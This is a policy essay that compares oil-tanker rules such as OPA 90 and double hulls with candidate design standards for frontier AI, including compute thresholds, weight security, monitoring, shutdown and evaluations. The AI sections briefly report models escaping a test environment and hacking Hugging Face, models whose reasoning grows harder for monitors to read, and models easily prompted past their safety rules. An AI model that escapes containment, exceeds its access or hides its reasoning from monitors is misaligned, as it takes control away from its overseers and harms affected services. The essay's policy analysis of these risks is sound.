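If owners can't or needn't pay for the worst spills, a regulator could also fine them for dangerous conduct before a spill happens. Gawande and Bohara (2005), in *Agency Problems in Law Enforcement*, work out how to combine these fines with penalties for spills. In their model, an owner chooses how much effort to put into maintaining a ship. The Coast Guard can't see that effort, but it can see spills and inspect the ship for violations.

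With no limit on liability, a fine for spills is enough:

fine for a spill = (damage + clean-up cost) ÷ probability of detection

If the Coast Guard detects half of all spills that cause $2 million of harm, it should charge the owner $4 million for each one it detects. The owner then expects to pay $2 million per spill, equal to the harm, and so puts the right amount of effort into preventing spills without anyone checking the ship.

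The Coast Guard could instead fine owners for violations, based on the expected harm. Gawande and Bohara borrow an example in which a substandard chemical tank has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. If detection is certain, a $10 million fine after a rupture and a $1 million fine for using the tank give the owner the same incentive. The smaller fine is easier for an owner to pay, but it requires the regulator to know how dangerous the violation is.

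A limit on liability makes it useful to have both. The fine for a spill rises with the harm until it reaches the limit, and the fine for violations covers the expected harm beyond it:

fine for violations = expected harm above the limit, given those violations ÷ probability that inspectors find them

Suppose the liability limit is $100 million and a certain violation carries a 1% chance of a $600 million spill. The expected harm above the limit is 1% of $500 million, or $5 million. If inspectors catch half of such violations, the fine should be $10 million.

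The 1% is hard to estimate. When Gawande and Bohara asked Coast Guard staff how likely a ship with, say, twenty violations was to spill a million gallons, the answers varied widely. In practice, the Coast Guard imposed no fines for violations found during inspections, and its fines for spills were too small to fit the model. A regulator can follow the formula only if it knows the risks, and few regulators know them well enough.

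OPA 90 links rules and liability without requiring anyone to estimate such probabilities. An owner can lose the federal limit on liability if a violation of a federal safety, construction or operating regulation caused the spill. *The Concept of Smart Mixes for Transboundary Environmental Harm*, by van Erp, Faure and colleagues, uses this as its example of a well-designed combination. The original limit for a ship of 50,000 gross tons was $60 million, so if the ship caused $500 million of damage, breaking a rule could cost its owner another $440 million. Under the international treaties, by contrast, an owner who breaks a construction rule keeps the limit unless the breach was also intentional or reckless.

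The threat of losing the liability limit is weaker where state law already makes liability unlimited, because the owner has less to lose. It is also weak against a one-ship company that can't pay the extra $440 million. A fine after an inspection, or detention in port, is more likely to affect such a company because its ship is still afloat and worth $40 million.

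## Which rules caused the fall

Double hulls, liability and inspections could each have prevented spills, but so could better navigation, higher oil prices or newer ships. One way to separate these causes is to check when each took effect and what pattern it should have left in the data. *Does ratification matter and do major conventions improve safety and decrease pollution* (Knapp and Franses, 2009) dates 45 milestones in shipping law and industry practice, and the table draws on that list.

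| Possible cause | When it took effect | Pattern it should leave |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rules and traffic lanes | 1977 | Fewer collisions among all kinds of ship |
| Inert gas systems | 1981 | Fewer fires and explosions on tankers |
| Port inspections | 1982 in Europe, stepped up in the US in 1994 | Fewer failures of hulls and machinery, first in Europe |
| MARPOL's ballast and tank-washing rules | 1983 | Fewer operational discharges, little change in accidental spills |
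| Crew training standards | 1984, revised in 1997 | Fewer human errors on all kinds of ship |
| OPA 90's liability rules | 1990 | A quick drop in US waters, whatever the type of hull |
| Double hulls | New ships from 1990 (US) and 1993 (worldwide), forced retirements from 1995 | A slow drop in spills but not in accidents |
| Vetting by oil companies | Reports shared from 1993 | Fewer accidents on the tankers they hire |
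| Safety management rules | 1998 for tankers | Fewer accidents of every kind |
| Fleet renewal | Gradually | Fewer structural failures as old ships leave |
| Oil trade and prices | Throughout, with a slump in trade in the early 1980s | Spills rise and fall with trade, and fall when oil is expensive |

An inert gas system fills the empty part of a cargo tank with gas too low in oxygen for oil vapour to burn. Vetting is an oil company's own check of a tanker before hiring it. The safety management rules are a management-based standard because they require each shipping company to write and follow its own procedures.

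The steepest fall in large spills, from 32 in 1979 to four in 1982, came too early for double hulls or OPA 90 to have caused it. The inert gas rules came at about the right time, especially if owners fitted the systems before they had to. The collision rules fit less well, because they had already been in force for two years when the 32 spills of 1979 occurred. Oil trade was shrinking, but by far less than the 88% fall in spills. Trade can't explain the later fall in spills at all, because it was growing by then. *Trends in oil spills from tanker ships 1995-2004* (Huijer, 2005) reports that seaborne oil trade grew steadily from 1985.

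Different causes can also produce the same pattern. Groundings caused roughly 24 spills a year in the 1970s and have caused about one every two years since 2010. Either better navigation or double bottoms would have that effect.

### Why double hulls can't explain the first American drop

American spills fell sharply just after OPA 90. The Coast Guard recorded 18 spills of more than a million gallons (about 3,400 tonnes) from tankers and barges between 1973 and 1990, an average of one a year, and none from 1991 to 1995. If the average had stayed at one a year, the chance of five years without one would have been less than 1%.

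The National Research Council concluded in 1998 that double hulls came too late to explain this decline, because forced retirements of single-hull tankers began only in 1995. The act also required the Coast Guard to make existing single-hull ships safer in the meantime, but the Coast Guard's operating rules took effect only in November 1996, and its 1997 structural rule required no changes. Some owners had bought double-hull tankers early, but these made up only 10% of the world fleet in 1994. The Council projected that converting the whole fleet would prevent four out of five spills from collisions and groundings. At that rate, converting a tenth of the fleet would prevent about 8% of them.

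In the summary of their study, the National Academies attribute the drop to owners' greater awareness of what a spill could cost them, OPA 90's liability provisions, inspections by port states and classification societies, and vetting by oil companies and terminals. The evidence for these explanations is much weaker than the evidence that double hulls were not the cause. People in the industry told the committee that the ships calling at American ports had improved, and members who worked in shipping agreed, but the committee couldn't confirm it. The Coast Guard's inspection data for 1990 did not include the number of ships inspected. In the full chapter, the committee is more cautious than in the summary and finds that the new port-state and classification programmes were too recent to explain the drop by themselves. Liability and the fear of it are therefore the leading explanation, largely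 by elimination.

### Homan and Steiner's estimates

Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, tried to measure the act's effect statistically. Both had worked for the Coast Guard, which enforces the act. They counted oil spills from tankers and barges in US waters from 1976 to 2004, once for spills over 10,000 gallons (about 34 tonnes) and once for those over 1,000 gallons. Their model treats the count as a Poisson variable, or uses a related distribution when the counts vary too much for that:

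ln(expected spills) = b₀ + b₁ × oil traffic + b₂ × number of tankers + b₃ × average tanker size + b₄ × oil price + b₅ × after 1990 + b₆ × double-hull share

The "after 1990" variable is 0 up to 1990 and 1 from 1991. Because the left side of the equation is a logarithm, changing this variable from 0 to 1 multiplies the expected number of spills by e^b₅. For the larger spills, b₅ is −0.993, so the multiplier is 0.37. The expected number of larger spills a year is therefore 63% lower after the act, with the other variables held constant.

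| Data | After 1990 (t-statistic) | Change in spills after 1990 | Double-hull share (t-statistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, over 10,000 gallons | −0.993 (−4.34) | −63% | −0.019 (−2.24) |
| Yearly, over 1,000 gallons | −0.593 (−4.08) | −45% | −0.040 (−7.35) |
| Quarterly, over 10,000 gallons | −1.152 (−5.53) | −68% | 0.507 (0.75) |
| Quarterly, over 1,000 gallons | −0.728 (−5.15) | −52% | −2.683 (−5.44) |

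A t-statistic above about 2 or below about -2 is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop after 1990 passes that test in all four versions. The double-hull effect passes in every version except the one for larger spills in the quarterly data. (The double-hull coefficients in the quarterly rows are on a different scale, presumably because the share there is a fraction instead of a percentage.) The quarterly data are not a strong check, because Homan and Steiner had to estimate some quarterly figures from yearly ones.

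They attribute the drop after 1990 to higher liability together with better inspections and audits. The model can't separate these, because it has no variable for liability. It also can't separate the effect of OPA 90 from that of the *Exxon Valdez* wreck or any other lasting change around 1991. Spills were already falling before the act, but the model has no time trend, so any gradual improvement in seamanship would inflate the estimated effect of OPA 90 or double hulls.

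The double-hull estimate is too large to be true. Based on yearly data on spills over 1,000 gallons, it implies that each percentage point of double hulls in the world fleet cuts spills by about 4%, which compounds to 86% fewer spills when half the fleet has double hulls. But even perfect hulls on half the ships would prevent only about half the spills. Double hulls were probably more common among ships trading to the United States than in the world fleet, which would explain part of the difference. The spill counts also include barges, which had most of the spills in US waters in the early 1990s, while the fleet data cover only tankers. The most likely explanation is that double hulls spread at the same time as vetting, port inspections and safety management, so the estimate for hulls includes the effects of all of them.

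Homan and Steiner also estimated what would have happened without OPA 90. They fitted the model to data from 1976–1990 and projected it forward. The projection for 2004 was 26 larger spills, compared with the five that occurred. With the lower threshold, it was 94 compared with seven. The projection rests on 15 yearly observations and assumes that the old relationships still held. That assumption appears to be wrong for larger spills, because the oil price, the number of tankers and their average size all had significant effects before 1990, but none did over the full period.

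In the early years, a rise of $30 a barrel in the oil price, in 2000 dollars, went with about 40% fewer larger spills, perhaps because owners take more care of a valuable cargo. Oil prices rose sharply after 1978, so part of the fall in spills in the early 1980s may have had nothing to do with regulation.

### Inspections, patrols and fines

Inspections do not appear to have caused the fall. Gawande and Bohara followed American-flagged tankers and barges from 1990 to 1998 and found that vessels inspected more did not spill less. The Coast Guard cut inspection time from 220 hours per tanker in 1992 to just over 100 in 1998, yet the share of vessels with a spill fell from 10% in 1990 to less than 5% in 1998.

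Their result doesn't prove that inspections are useless. If the Coast Guard already inspected each ship for as long as was worthwhile, an extra hour would achieve little even if the first few hours achieved a lot. Among tankers, 10% more violations were associated with about 8% more spills, so inspectors could evidently recognise a dangerous ship, but they rarely penalised the owner. The study also left out foreign-flagged ships, which made up most of the tankers calling at American ports and were the main target of the port inspections that the Coast Guard stepped up in 1994.

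Monitoring crews seems to have been more effective than inspecting equipment. Cohen reports in *Oil Spills* that tankers spilled less when the Coast Guard monitored their oil transfers, and that random port patrols also helped. Later evidence is more mixed. Hull inspections reduced the amount lost in transfer spills between 1991 and 1995, but machinery inspections did not, and patrols by air or boat did not affect how much oil reached the water. These measures can't explain the fall in large spills, because loading and unloading caused none of the spills above 700 tonnes between 1995 and 2004, according to Huijer's figures, reproduced by DeCola.

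Fines were mostly too small to matter. Gawande and Bohara report that most cases carried a maximum fine of $10,000, and that from 1994 the Coast Guard also issued $100 tickets that owners could pay by mail. *Deterrence theory and marine oil spills* (Weber and Crew, 2000) compared 46 Coast Guard regions and found evidence that severe and swift penalties reduce pollution. Cohen reports their estimate that raising the fine for a large spill from $1 to $2 a gallon would halve the amount spilled. That is hard to believe, because legal claims of $30,000 a tonne come to about $100 a gallon, so the higher fine would have added only about 1% to what an owner could expect to pay. Regions with heavier fines may have differed in other ways that affected spills.

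### Worldwide studies

Studies of the world fleet tend to attribute more of the fall to design. Glen (2010), in *Modelling the impact of double hull technology on oil spill numbers*, modelled ITOPF's counts from 1970 to 2005 to estimate how many spills there would have been without double hulls. He found that changes in regulatory regimes were insignificant. American liability should have reduced spills mainly in American waters, which are a small part of the world total, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Homan and Steiner. A model can also mistakenly attribute the effects of other gradual changes to the spread of double hulls, which was itself gradual, but not to a rule that it switches on at a single date.

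Glen's data also start in 1970, when many medium-sized spills went unreported. ITOPF's *Accidental Tanker Oil Spill Statistics* (2001) shows that the count had reached 91 by 1974, the year ITOPF set up its database. The rise that Glen's model has to explain therefore mostly reflects better reporting.

Knapp and Franses used monthly data on 50,367 accidents to all kinds of ship between 1977 and 2007, and controlled for safety inspections and the shipping market. Safety improved and pollution fell as more countries ratified a convention, but the results were mixed when conventions entered into force. Reductions were most common after rules on safety management and pollution, and smallest after rules on training and working conditions. But ratifications accumulate over time, so they would correlate with any steady improvement, whatever its cause.

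An update, *Empirical analysis of the effectiveness of the legislative framework* (2022), covers 116 milestones up to 2020. It found that the safety management code and MARPOL's oil rules were among those that had the desired effect. Regional measures did better than global ones, which the study attributes to stronger enforcement. Rules entered into force almost four years after adoption on average, and shipowners often complied before then. The dates in the table are therefore weaker evidence of which rules caused the fall. MARPOL, for example, could have changed ships before 1983, though its ballast and washing rules would still have done little about accidents.

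### The missing comparison group

A better test would compare regulated tankers with similar ones that no new rule affected, but there were none. The worldwide double-hull rule followed OPA 90 within two years, and the other changes overlapped with both. The Coast Guard's records also identified the vessel in only about 10% of major casualties, so the National Research Council could not check whether old ships spilled more.

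One rough comparison is between the United States and the world. American spills of more than a million gallons fell from one a year to none in the early 1990s, while the number of large spills worldwide fell by only 18% between the 1980s and the 1990s. Double hulls were still rare everywhere, so something specific to the United States probably made the difference, and OPA 90's liability provisions are the obvious candidate. But some of the American improvement may have come from moving risk to other countries, if owners sent their best ships to the United States and their worst elsewhere.

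The other comparison uses the Aframax tanker figures in DeCola. The oldest single-hull ships kept the same basic design throughout, so if crews, traffic lanes and inspections had improved greatly, these ships should have spilled less often too.

| Ships | Period | Ship-years | Accidents per 1,000 ship-years | Spills per 1,000 ship-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest single hulls | 1978–1990 | 4,119 | 115 | 6.8 |
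| Oldest single hulls | 1991–2003 | 2,127 | 49 | 6.6 |
| Double hulls | 1991–2003 | 2,122 | 25 | 1.9 |

The oldest ships had less than half as many recorded accidents in the later period, but almost the same rate of spills. People may have stopped reporting minor accidents. The ships had also aged, which could have cancelled out an improvement in how crews ran them. With only 42 spills across both periods, the true change in the spill rate could be anything from a halving to an increase of about 80%. Still, the data give no sign that better operation alone made old tankers spill less often, and they suggest that replacing those tankers reduced spills.

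### How much credit each rule deserves

Without the double-hull mandate, owners would still have scrapped the tankers of the 1970s, many of them before any legal deadline, as the National Academies expected. In 1990, when owners were free to choose double hulls, only 4% of the world's tankers had them, so most replacements would probably have been single-hull ships with the protectively placed ballast tanks that MARPOL already required. Among the Aframax tankers, such ships had 5.4 spills per thousand ship-years, nearly three times the rate for double hulls, though there were few spills and the tonnage of oil lost was similar.

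Collisions and groundings caused about 70% of the oil spilled from tankers and barges in the Council's data, and 85% of large spills in Huijer's. If double hulls prevent four-fifths of those spills, as the Council projected, they cut the total number by 56% to 68%. There were 1.8 large spills a year in the 2010s, so without double hulls there would have been roughly four to six. Large spills fell by 23 a year between the 1970s and the 2010s, and the mandate would account for two to four of those 23. It would also account for about 40% to 65% of the fall since the 1990s. Double hulls almost certainly helped, because the engineering calculations, the Aframax record and the spill sizes that Yip and colleagues analysed all support that conclusion. The size of the effect is less certain, because the four-fifths figure comes from simulated accidents.

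Liability probably caused much of the American drop after 1990. Homan and Steiner's estimate of 45% to 63%, from yearly data, is best read as an upper limit on liability's effect because it includes everything else that changed at the same time. Liability explains little of the worldwide fall unless owners who feared American courts also ran their ships more carefully elsewhere. Vetting, port inspections and safety management may have prevented many accidents, but the evidence is too weak to estimate how many each prevented.

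This supports the premise that mandatory design standards achieved something liability and markets would not have, at least for the number of spills. The premise that rules caused much of the fall is harder to establish, because about two-thirds of the drop in large spills came before the 1990s, when the evidence is poorest. Inert gas, safer navigation, expensive oil and shrinking trade could each plausibly explain that earlier drop. It would be mainly due to a design standard if inert gas was the main cause, since the rule required specific equipment, but would owe little to regulation if the main cause was the price of oil.

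## What a design standard for frontier AI could specify

The fourth premise of the tanker argument is that frontier AI has features a rule can specify and an inspector can check. Inspectors could check whether every model's name begins with A, but requiring this would not make models safer. A feature worth requiring also needs the other properties that made the second hull a good thing to regulate.

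### What made the hull a good thing to regulate

Engineers knew why a second hull kept oil in the ship, and could estimate how much oil it would save before many double-hulled tankers existed. The technology was stable, so a 2-metre gap between the hulls worked as well on a tanker built in 2010 as on one built in 1995. Inspection was cheap because a surveyor could measure the gap, and the second hull would still be in place the next year. The rule also applied equally to rivals, since every owner who wanted the American trade had to buy the extra steel, whatever flag the ship flew.

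As with bilge filters, requiring a feature does little good unless the feature reliably reduces the harm. A rule that works can stop working if the technology changes. Costly inspection and unequal treatment mainly affect whether firms obey. The double hull wasn't ideal, because regulators overlooked ships with only one tank across their width, but it had all four properties to a high degree.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, give a similar list for AI. They want to limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. They think a workable definition must cover activities whose restriction would slow progress, be simple enough for experts to agree on, and still work when companies relabel their activities to avoid it. Relabelling was a smaller problem with tankers because it is hard to pass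 off a single hull as a double hull.

### Training compute

Laws on frontier AI usually start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's 2025 frontier AI law (SB 53) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

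A common approximation for training compute is six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with a trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens would take about 10^26 operations (6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13). A developer knows the number of weights and tokens before training starts, much as a shipyard knows a tanker's deadweight before building it, and an auditor can compare the resulting estimate with how long the chips ran.

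But compute is only a loose guide to what a model can do, whereas a tanker's deadweight limits how much oil it can spill. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of those models had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by an anonymous forum contributor, called this really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" models.

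That qualification matters under SB 53 because a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training even one model above the threshold, according to the statutory definitions on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Anthropic would stay covered if any of its models had crossed the threshold. But a rival that matched those models using 9 × 10^25 operations, and never trained a larger one, would not be covered.

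Efficient models can also be less secure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose latest models at the time fell below the threshold. US government tests indicated that they were far easier to hijack or to prompt into breaking their safety rules than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Legislators could lower the threshold, but it would soon need lowering again. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to drop to 3.7 × 10^24 after three years to cover the same ability, and it would by then cover many more developers. SB 53 provides for yearly reviews of its definitions, the first due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The reviewers can only recommend changes to the Legislature, which then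 has to pass an amendment.

A law could also define frontier AI by its abilities, without a compute threshold, as the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) does. Developers couldn't avoid such a definition by using compute more efficiently, but nobody would know for certain whether it covered a model until after the developer had trained and tested it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs agree on common limits, measured partly by pretraining loss, and stop at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to go on. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of 2.08. If the probability were one in six, the loss would be 1.79.

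Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. Loss reflects only the first stage of training, before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. A developer could therefore make its models more capable without changing the loss. Regulators would also have to specify the test text, because loss depends on how predictable the text is.

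These thresholds determine which models a rule covers, but not what their developers must do. A cap on compute would be closer to a design standard. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute, with independent auditors checking the figures. They roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In supplements to the proposal, they concede that companies under pressure could game the basic audit, but argue that further measures could hold the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough for a cap, but the auditors would need a log of every job a company runs on its chips.

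### Security, monitoring, shutdown and architecture

Weight security resembles a hull more than any other candidate does, because it puts a barrier around something that is dangerous if it escapes. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. A rule could require developers to encrypt the weights, restrict who can read them and limit how fast data leaves the servers. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and the servers can send out only 1 megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to copy them. (A busy chatbot service sends more text than that, so the limit would have to apply to small groups of machines.)

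Inspectors could hire hackers to test the security around a model's weights, though they would have to repeat the test as methods of attack improved. Security doesn't prevent harm from a model that is still under its developer's control. It is also irrelevant to developers that publish their weights, so the rule would burden only their rivals that don't.

Monitoring has a less certain link to harm. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes Anthropic's use of black-box monitors, which read a model's outputs and written reasoning, and white-box monitors, which inspect the activity inside the network. Black-box monitors may be becoming less useful. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that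 of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a law had required developers to read their models' reasoning, they could have complied fully while learning less and less from it. Anthropic already uses white-box tools in some of its monitors, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

A regulator might prefer to require training that makes models behave well in the first place. According to Lindsey, such training often generalises poorly, and efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An inspector could confirm that a developer had completed the training and still know little about how the model would act in an unfamiliar situation.

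Shutdown is simpler to justify, since a model that isn't running can't do anything. A draft of SB 1047, an earlier California bill, came close to a design standard by requiring developers, before training a model, to have the means to shut it down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and later signed the narrower SB 53, as Pho (2026) recounts in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Newsom now supports a version of the idea. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents recommendations for verified shutdown protocols and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

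An inspector could test the shutdown protocol with a timed drill. The drill wouldn't show whether staff would notice a real problem in time, or whether managers would switch off a model that thousands of businesses relied on. Developers also can't shut down copies outside their control. A rule that held them responsible for copies other people had downloaded would amount to a ban on publishing weights, but exempting those copies would put the lightest duty on the developers with the least control over their models.

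Limits on architecture would be design standards in the strictest sense. A law could, for instance, prohibit models that pass their reasoning from one step to the next in a form people can't read, and inspectors could check the code for this. But Lindsey worries that more capable models do more of their thinking without putting it into words, and that could happen in a model of any permitted design. A prohibition might also rule out a safer architecture that nobody has invented yet, much as the American double-hull rule shut out the mid-deck tanker.

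### Evaluations and the missing causal theory

Many proposals would require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it or use it internally. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues argue that these tests can't do for AI what crash tests do for cars.

A regulator can test only a sample of situations, and needs a causal theory to draw conclusions about the others. For cars, part of the theory is Newton's second law:

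force = mass × acceleration

A car that withstands a crash at 50 km/h should also withstand one at 30, because a slower crash involves less deceleration and so less force. Similarly, doctors scale many drug doses to body weight, so trial results from patients of one weight indicate what will happen to others of similar weight.

Nobody has such a theory for deep learning. During training, a network picks up whatever correlations help it predict, and people can't tell which ones it relies on. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with a set of safe and dangerous requests. By chance, all the dangerous requests contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do. The toy could pass by refusing every request that contains "help", and then tell a child how to build a bomb if the child asks without using that word. Real systems have made similar mistakes. One learned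 to answer yes to any question containing "Do you see a", and another labelled every sports picture as tennis.

Mathematical proof offers little help so far. Even checking that a language model will start every sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input, is NP-complete, which means no one knows an efficient way to do it in general. Stanovsky and colleagues would therefore require human approval wherever AI does high-risk work, and clear warnings about possible failures for other uses.

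One reply is that regulators can learn a lot from a random sample without knowing how a model works. If a model fails at a rate r, the chance that it handles n random requests without a failure is (1 − r)^n. This chance is 5% when r is about 3/n, so a model that handled 3,000 random requests safely would, with 95% confidence, fail on fewer than one in 1,000 similar requests. Drug trials work partly this way, and Stanovsky and colleagues accept that approved drugs have side effects nobody can explain.

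The calculation also shows the limits of the reply. At 10 million requests a day, one failure in 1,000 would still mean 10,000 failures a day. And the calculation holds only if future requests resemble the sample. They stop resembling it when people deliberately look for requests that get past the safeguards, a problem that doesn't arise when a tanker accidentally hits a reef.

Safety tests can still be useful when a model fails them. If a model gives working instructions for a weapon, that proves it can produce such instructions, whatever mechanism produced them. Poor scores on tests of ability used to be reassuring, because a model that couldn't do an easier task presumably couldn't do a dangerous one. But models now do well on so many tests that this argument is getting weaker, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026).

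Researchers might eventually supply the missing theory by working out how networks compute their answers, but a complete account now looks less likely than it did. Lindsey's team has moved away from trying to explain networks fully, and Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report a similar change at Google DeepMind. Stanovsky and colleagues have a strong case against treating a passed test as a certificate of safety, though they go too far if they mean that testing is pointless.

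Evaluations are also hard for outsiders to check. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous even to researchers at METR and Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. More access would solve the problem of redactions but would not make the evidence less ambiguous.

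### How the candidates compare with the hull

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Requirement | Known link to harm | Stable technology | Cheap inspection | Equal for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second hull | Strong | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weight security | Strong for theft only | Partly | Moderate | Not if some publish their weights |
| Compute threshold | Weak | No | Fairly cheap | Favours efficient developers |
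| Monitoring | Moderate | No | No, must be continuous | Only among those that host their models |
| Shutdown | Strong until copies spread | Mostly | Yes, by drill | Only among those that host their models |
| Architecture limits | Mostly unknown | No | Moderate | Yes |
| Evaluations | Strong only when a model fails | No | No | Yes, if everyone takes the same tests |

Weight security and shutdown are the strongest candidates for a design standard. Both control where a model runs and who can reach it, so a regulator can specify them without understanding what the model has learned. Similarly, a tanker's hull works the same way whatever grade of crude it carries. Requirements on the model's own behaviour are much weaker candidates. The fourth premise therefore holds for a few features around the model, which could prevent theft or cut short an emergency but would not stop a model from giving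 a user dangerous advice.

### Which kind of standard AI laws contain

Legislators have mostly avoided design standards. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes a management-based law, under which large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each model they release. The bill sets no particular standards for what these documents contain. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028.

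The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, reduce their risks and protect them against theft, but leaves the methods largely open. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code is more detailed than the Act, but it too relies mainly on frameworks and reports that the developers write themselves.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader mix that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This waiting period fits none of the three kinds of standard, because it prescribes conduct instead of a feature, a result or a plan. The closest parallel in transport is a speed limit. An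 inspector could enforce the waiting period by checking dates, but its effect on safety would depend on what the developer did with the time.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would prohibit superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits. If a trait describes what a system can do, the ban is a performance standard, and enforcing it requires the tests that Stanovsky and colleagues distrust. If a trait describes how a system works inside, the ban is a design standard and has all the difficulties of architecture limits. *Reason* magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists, so its drafters may not have found traits that only future systems have.

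| Law or proposal | Status | Main requirement | Kind of standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed | Means of full shutdown before training | Partly design |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Published risk framework and model reports | Management-based |
| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from January 2027 | Published safety framework | Management-based |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | In force from January 2027 | Safety framework, with audits from 2028 | Management-based |
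| EU AI Act and code | In force | Evaluation, risk reduction and security | Management-based |
| California recommendations | Proposed in November 2026 | State-set baseline, independent tests, shutdown, power to cap AI self-improvement | Mixed |
| Amodei's proposals | Proposed in November 2026 | Risk assessments, outside tests, power to block training, waiting period | Mostly management-based |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September 2026 | No superintelligence or precursor traits | Prohibition |

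### Whether management-based rules are enough

AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend SB 53 on similar grounds. A government may entrench rules that don't work if it acts early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits. They see SB 53 as a way to avoid both risks, because it lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, choose their own safeguards and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later rules. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims.

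Shipping offers some support for this approach. The 1998 safety management code seems to have worked, judging by the 2022 update of Knapp and Franses's study. But the code applied to ships that already had to meet detailed requirements for hulls, tanks and inert gas. Even if a captain's written procedures were mediocre, the ship still had its second hull. AI developers have no comparable technical rules to fall back on if their plans are poor.

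The main objection is that a company can write an undemanding plan and follow it. According to the Assembly's analysis, SB 53 requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, so a thin plan might well comply. Pho reports that the law also did not cover a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

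The recommendations that Newsom released in November would have the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California has also passed laws to create a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. These bodies could become something like classification societies, which check ships against technical rules. But without such rules for AI, an auditor can confirm only that a company did what it said it would.

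Different safeguards can have different kinds of rule. Regulators know too little about monitors and evaluations to prescribe them in detail, so a management-based rule is probably the best available. The reasons for securing model weights and being able to shut a model down are already clear, so a state could set a minimum for both now and leave companies free to do more.

### The pace problem

Nearly 25 years passed between OPA 90 and the last American deadline for single-hull tankers. The rule still suited tankers at the end of that period because they had hardly changed. Frontier models change much faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes in half of its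 attempts.

| Delay | Length | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Between yearly reviews of SB 53's definitions | 12 months | 10 times |
| Between OPA 90 and the adoption of the worldwide double-hull rule | About 19 months | 40 times |
| Between adoption and entry into force of an average shipping rule | Almost 48 months | 10,000 times |

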